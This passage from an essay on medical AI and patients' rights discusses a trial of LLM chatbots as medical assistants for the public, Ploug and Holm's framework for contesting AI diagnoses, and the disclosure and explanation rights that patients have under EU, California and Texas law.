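Patients can also ask a chatbot themselves, which makes them operators as well as decision-subjects. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey which found that about one in six American adults used a chatbot for health information at least once a month. It also cites a news story about a child whose chronic pain ChatGPT explained after 17 doctors had failed to. Such stories show that a chatbot can help, but people are less likely to tell a newspaper when a chatbot misses the answer.

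Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants then decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

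The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions. The results show where information was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

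After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. About a quarter of the models' correct answers did not appear in the conversation, and participants left about half of those that did out of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not clearly differ in how well they chose what to do, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

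Part of the first loss arose because participants left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors interview their patients partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

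Participants also lost accuracy when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. Clinicians can have the same difficulty, but patients have much less medical knowledge.

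These models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. More knowledge alone would not close the gap, because the 2024 models already identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario. The participants were also healthy people playing a role. Someone with a real headache can notice and report a new symptom, but may be too frightened or ill to type a careful description.

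A doctor can use the same findings when a patient arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis. If she asks "What did you tell it?", she may learn of a symptom he didn't mention to the chatbot, or one he mentioned to it but not to her. She can then explain why the chatbot's diagnosis does or doesn't fit, which is the comparison that Ploug and Holm's surprised patient needs.

A chatbot could also give a patient limited help in understanding a clinic's own tool. If the man awaiting a hip replacement typed in "risk score 0.12, main factors age and creatinine", it could explain creatinine well. But he would have to tell it which injury the score predicted, whether the hospital had checked the score's calibration, and that he had been ill when he gave the blood sample. He would know the first two only if the hospital had told him.

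### What a patient needs to contest a diagnosis

A patient who understands a diagnosis may still think it is wrong. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that this is what explanations should allow for. In their view, a right to say "I disagree" is empty without the information needed to make the disagreement count. They list 13 pieces of information under four headings:

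| What the patient may contest | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Use of personal data | The types of data used and where they came from |
| Possible bias | The training data, who labelled it, and any tests for bias |
| Performance | The tool's accuracy, how anyone tested it, the main factors in this diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a new decision |
| Division of work | What the AI did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible |

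Ploug and Holm don't expect a doctor to recite this list. Most patients will be satisfied with an ordinary explanation, and the hospital and developer need only have the rest ready for those who ask. But Ploug and Holm argue that patients should always be told that the doctor received and used AI advice, because otherwise they would not know there was anything to ask about. Holm (2024) adds a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI involvement.

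Much of the list consists of facts about the tool and the people who use it, so a hospital could provide those items even for a model that nobody can interpret. Ploug and Holm therefore claim that contestability does not reduce accuracy. This is slightly too optimistic, because the list also includes the main factors in the individual diagnosis. For an opaque model, these have to come from methods such as heat maps, which can be wrong, so a patient could contest a factor that the model had barely used.

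They also hold that patients should be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis in a similar way, since doctors can be biased and can't fully describe their own reasoning either. Patients can't ask for a doctor's training data, but they can ask what other diagnoses the doctor considered and what would change the doctor's mind.

### When nobody mentions the tool

The emergency department patient with chest pain shows what can happen when this one disclosure is missing. Suppose his pain had spread to his left arm but nobody recorded it. The tool showed "low risk", and the doctor told him his tests looked reassuring. He still feels unwell and doubts that he should go home.

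The patient doesn't know that a program assessed him without information about his arm, so he can't contest the use of his data. He also can't ask whether the program's developers tested it on people like him, or how often it misses a heart attack. He wrongly believes that the doctor reached her conclusion from the tests alone. Even if the hospital had all 13 pieces of information on file, he would have no reason to request any of them.

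A patient who isn't told what information the program used can still say, "I'm worried about the pain in my arm." A good doctor would then reconsider the diagnosis and perhaps run the program again with the new information. Patients contested diagnoses this way long before AI, and doing so may protect him better than any fact about the training data. But he has to guess which detail matters. If the doctor told him, "The program used your blood tests, your ECG and the symptoms we wrote down," he would have a reason to check that the list was complete.

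A second opinion may not help either if nobody mentions the tool. Another doctor in the same department who enters the same incomplete record will see the same "low risk". The patient would take this as independent confirmation, although both opinions relied on the same output. To get a separate opinion, he would have to know to ask for a doctor who had not seen the score.

The duty to disclose is harder to apply to tools that run in the background, such as Epic's sepsis model, because nobody could discuss every score the model calculates for a patient. Ploug and Holm's duty applies when the clinician has received and used advice, so it would cover an alert that prompted a blood test. A septic patient whose score stayed low may have the strongest reason to complain, but it is less clear whether the duty covers that patient, because the software gave no warning for anyone to use.

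A hospital could tell all patients on admission which tools run in the background, have clinicians mention any output that affects a decision, and store the scores so that patients can ask for them later. The admission notice would be easy to ignore, and a very ill patient might never read it. But a relative who had read it could ask a nurse, "Has the sepsis program flagged him?" If not, the relative could describe what the program might have missed, such as confusion that began an hour ago, while there was still time to act.

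## What the law entitles patients to be told

The law often requires much less disclosure than a careful hospital would give its patients, and the requirements differ among the European Union, California and Texas.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells her family doctor that her bowel habits have changed. A tool takes her age, symptoms and blood results from her record and estimates a 2% chance of bowel cancer. The clinic normally refers patients to a specialist at 3% or above. Her doctor examines her, looks at the estimate and decides not to refer her. She might want three things from the clinic, and a law can give her one without the others: notice that software contributed to the decision, a reason for the decision, and a chance to refuse the tool or have a person reconsider her case.

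### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, a patient's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

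Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions under Article 22, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Missing a referral could delay a cancer diagnosis, so the effect on this woman is probably significant enough. It is less clear that the decision was automated, because a doctor made it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar problem in a case about loans, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called "SCHUFA" after the German credit agency involved.

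A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU Court of Justice held that the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

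The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### Whether a doctor's review changes this

One way Article 22 could apply to the bowel-cancer score is through the doctor's decision, which might count as solely automated if his part in it was a formality. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who examined the patient and was free to refer her meets that standard, but one who approved a list of 60 scores without opening the records probably does not.

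Under SCHUFA, the score could also be a decision itself if the doctor draws strongly on it. This depends on how far the score determined the outcome, even if the doctor had the power to disagree.

The Court did not set a percentage, and a high rate of agreement between doctors and the score proves little. Suppose 200 of the clinic's patients score below 3% and the doctors refer only two of them. That resembles the banks' "almost all cases", but most of these patients have nothing seriously wrong and would have gone home anyway. If the doctors had meant to refer 20 and changed their minds about 18 after seeing the score, the score effectively determined the outcome, but if they had meant to refer three and changed their minds about one, it was closer to advice. Few clinics record what a doctor intended before the score appeared, so a patient would struggle to prove which happened.

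There are also reasons to limit SCHUFA to similar cases. The CJEU relied partly on the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved. A clinic that runs a tool on its own patients is normally responsible for the data, and the vendor processes it for the clinic. The clinic therefore can't say that somebody else made the score, and it can require the vendor by contract to help explain it.

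Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the patient never invokes it. Under a broad reading, a hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest for any medical score, because the score uses health data. An unconscious patient could not give explicit consent before a sepsis program calculated a score.

Most medical scores therefore probably fall outside Article 22 if a clinician genuinely reviews them, but a signature alone is not enough. Hospitals that tell their staff to follow a cut-off run the greatest risk of falling under the article. The Court's two leading rulings concern credit, so they don't settle the question for medicine.

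### What a meaningful explanation contains

In the second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

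The Court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. It must show people which of their data the system used, and it is required even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

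If this right applied to the bowel-cancer score, the clinic could tell the patient:

> "The program used your age, your symptoms and your blood count from March, and gave a score of 2%. If your record had shown that you were losing weight, the score would have been 4%, and we would normally have referred you."

If she has lost five kilos and nobody recorded it, she now knows what to contest. A page of coefficients would have been accurate but much less useful to her.

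Hospitals that use language models could struggle to meet the Court's "actually applied" standard, because the reason a model writes may not match how it reached its output.

A company also cannot refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

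If the doctor's review takes the score outside Article 22, the patient still has the ordinary right of access to her data. That right should cover a stored score, since the Court treated the credit profile as something the customer could obtain. She could check the entries about her and ask the clinic to correct them, but she would have no clear right to be told how the tool used them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

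The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which does not require a decision to be solely automated, so a doctor's review would not remove it. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right arises when an organisation bases a decision on a listed system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must be good enough to let people challenge the decision.

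Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.

Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, cites a lawyer's estimate that this covers devices from roughly Class IIa upwards, which leaves out the simplest ones. These systems come under Annex I, so Article 86 does not apply to them unless they also fall under Annex III. The woman with the bowel-cancer score would probably not be entitled to an explanation under that article.

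The right to an explanation has an odd boundary. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes, among its examples, software that health authorities use to decide who is eligible for a screening invitation, such as for a mammogram. A woman could therefore ask why software left her off the list, but not why other software gave her mammogram a low score, even though that score might be the reason her cancer was missed. Device law requires the mammogram software to be safe enough to sell, but doesn't entitle her to an explanation of her own result.

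Some tools may fall under both annexes. Under Annex III, the Commission lists software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. If such software also gives clinical guidance and counts as a medical device, both sets of rules apply, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The law firm adds that the Commission's draft guidelines treat gait analysis that sorts patients by disease stage as biometric categorisation, another Annex III use. Heart tracings could also count as biometric data. If the final guidelines keep this reading, Article 86 could apply to some diagnostic tools.

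### When the AI Act's rules apply

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the final compromise rejected a proposal to stop these rules from applying directly to medical devices.

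The amendments did not expressly postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under the Act's general timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026, so a patient could argue that she already has the right. A hospital could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system are among those postponed, so no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The hospital has the better argument, because Article 86 is hard to apply without that definition.

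The Act's rules apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a triage tool in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to give its patients an Article 86 explanation.

From December 2027, organisations that use Annex III systems to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used. Like Article 86, this duty applies only to Annex III systems, so it would not cover the bowel-cancer score either.

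### California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages to patients, not decisions about their care. A clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

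The notice requirement also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. Messages drafted by Stanford's tool for explaining test results qualify because a physician reviews each one before sending it. The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone check what the model wrote. But the law does not specify how careful the review must be, so the clinic does not have to notify the patient even if the physician approved the draft in five seconds without comparing it with the results.

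AB 3030 would not help the woman with the bowel-cancer score, because the tool produced a number for her doctor and he spoke to her himself. Licensing authorities and the state's medical boards enforce the law.

California's SB 1120 also requires a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, and AB 489 bars AI products from implying that they are licensed clinicians. From January 2027, state privacy regulations give people rights over some automated decisions about healthcare, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The regulations also exempt most medical records, which other privacy laws cover.

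### Texas

The same patient would have a stronger claim to disclosure in Texas. SB 1188, whose AI rules took effect in September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations drawn from a patient's record, if they review the records it creates. They must disclose that use to their patients. Unlike in California, a doctor's review does not remove the duty to disclose. The law does not specify what the doctor must say or when, so "we use AI to help with diagnosis" on a registration form might be enough.

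HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires that patients receive a disclosure when a provider uses an AI system in relation to health care. They must receive it by the date the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The drafting is awkward because the required disclosure comes from a provision about government agencies whose AI systems interact with the public. Patients must be told that they are interacting with AI. That makes sense for a chatbot, but patients do not interact with a score that only their doctor sees, so SB 1188 fits that case better.

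Neither SB 1188 nor HB 149 entitles the patient to an explanation or allows her to sue. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties under both laws. Under SB 1188, these start at $5,000 for a negligent violation. Under HB 149, the attorney general must first give the provider 60 days to fix the problem.

In either state, federal privacy law gives patients access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. The woman could probably get a copy of a stored score this way, as she could in Europe, but not an explanation of how the tool produced it.

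### Federal pressure and other states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also asked for a list of burdensome ones, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one does not excuse doctors in Texas from the state's disclosure rules. Congress could override such rules, and a court could strike one down, but a challenger would have to contend with the states' long-standing power to regulate medical practice, including what doctors must disclose.

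Some states have narrower rules. Utah requires licensed professionals to disclose certain high-risk interactions with generative AI, such as those that provide medical advice. A 2025 Illinois law requires therapists to get written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session. This gives the patient a real choice, because the therapist can take notes by hand instead.

### Informed consent

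I. Glenn Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that US law generally does not make doctors liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. A patient might argue that the duty to obtain informed consent to treatment, which applies in every state, includes telling her about AI, but doctors also draw on textbooks, lectures and conversations with colleagues, and nobody expects them to list these.

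Cohen thought the case for disclosure was stronger when the patient asks, when the model is especially opaque, when it has an outsized influence on the decision, and when the clinic uses it to save money rather than to improve care. Even in those cases, he considered the outcome uncertain.

Roughly half the states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. California uses the patient standard, and in *Moore v. Regents* (1990) its Supreme Court also required doctors to disclose financial or research interests that might affect their judgement. If a clinic paid its doctors a bonus for making fewer referrals, that ruling would help a patient more than any argument about AI. Texas limits nondisclosure claims to risks or hazards of the care itself, and the use of an AI score is not clearly a risk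 or hazard.

She would have another difficulty in both states, because informed-consent law mostly concerns treatment a doctor proposes, and her doctor proposed none. Her complaint is really that he should have referred her, which is a matter for negligence law.

Later writers have disagreed about whether doctors have an ethical duty to tell patients they use AI when the law does not require it. Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, rejects a general duty. He warns that mandatory disclosure could give hospitals and vendors a way to avoid blame for using a system badly. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, would make disclosure depend on how much harm a tool could do and whether the patient could act on the information.

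### Whether general notices are worth having

A general notice, usually on a form or a website, tells every patient that a clinic uses AI. The main argument for it is that patients can't use their other rights if they don't know about the AI. A notice also costs little and makes secret use of AI harder to defend.

If every clinic uses some AI, a notice saying "we may use AI in your care" soon gives patients no useful information. Suppose a hospital runs 40 tools and two of them affect a patient's treatment. She can't tell from a notice about all 40 which two to ask about. The notice may also reduce her trust in the hospital, and the hospital could later cite it as proof that she accepted the risk.

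Most of these objections are to vague notices. They apply much less to one sentence at the time of the decision, such as "A program put your risk at 2%, and that is partly why I'm not referring you." Texas could require something close to this by specifying that doctors must disclose their use of AI when it affects a decision. The table shows what each set of rules would give a patient whose doctor used a score and reviewed it properly.

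| Rules | Notice that AI was used | Reason for this decision | Refusal or human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if Article 22 applies | Yes | Yes | Human review, and a right to contest |
| GDPR, if it does not | No specific right | Access to her data, but not the logic | No specific right |
| AI Act, Annex III systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, but the start date is disputed | No |
| California's AB 3030 | No | No | No |
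| Texas's SB 1188 | Yes | No | No |

The last column has the fewest entries, and a full right to refuse AI would be hard to provide. A patient can decline a treatment, but a hospital can't easily switch off a sepsis alert or a drug-interaction warning for one person, and doing so might endanger that patient. A doctor who has seen a system's score can't forget it either. The Swedish mammography trial could offer women a reading without AI because it already had two radiologists reading examinations in the control group.

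A right to a review by a second clinician who has not seen the score would be more practical. If 2% of a clinic's 10,000 patients asked for a review each year and each took 15 minutes, the clinic would need 50 hours of clinician time a year. The review would help the woman with bowel symptoms more than a notice would, particularly if the second doctor asked whether she had lost weight.
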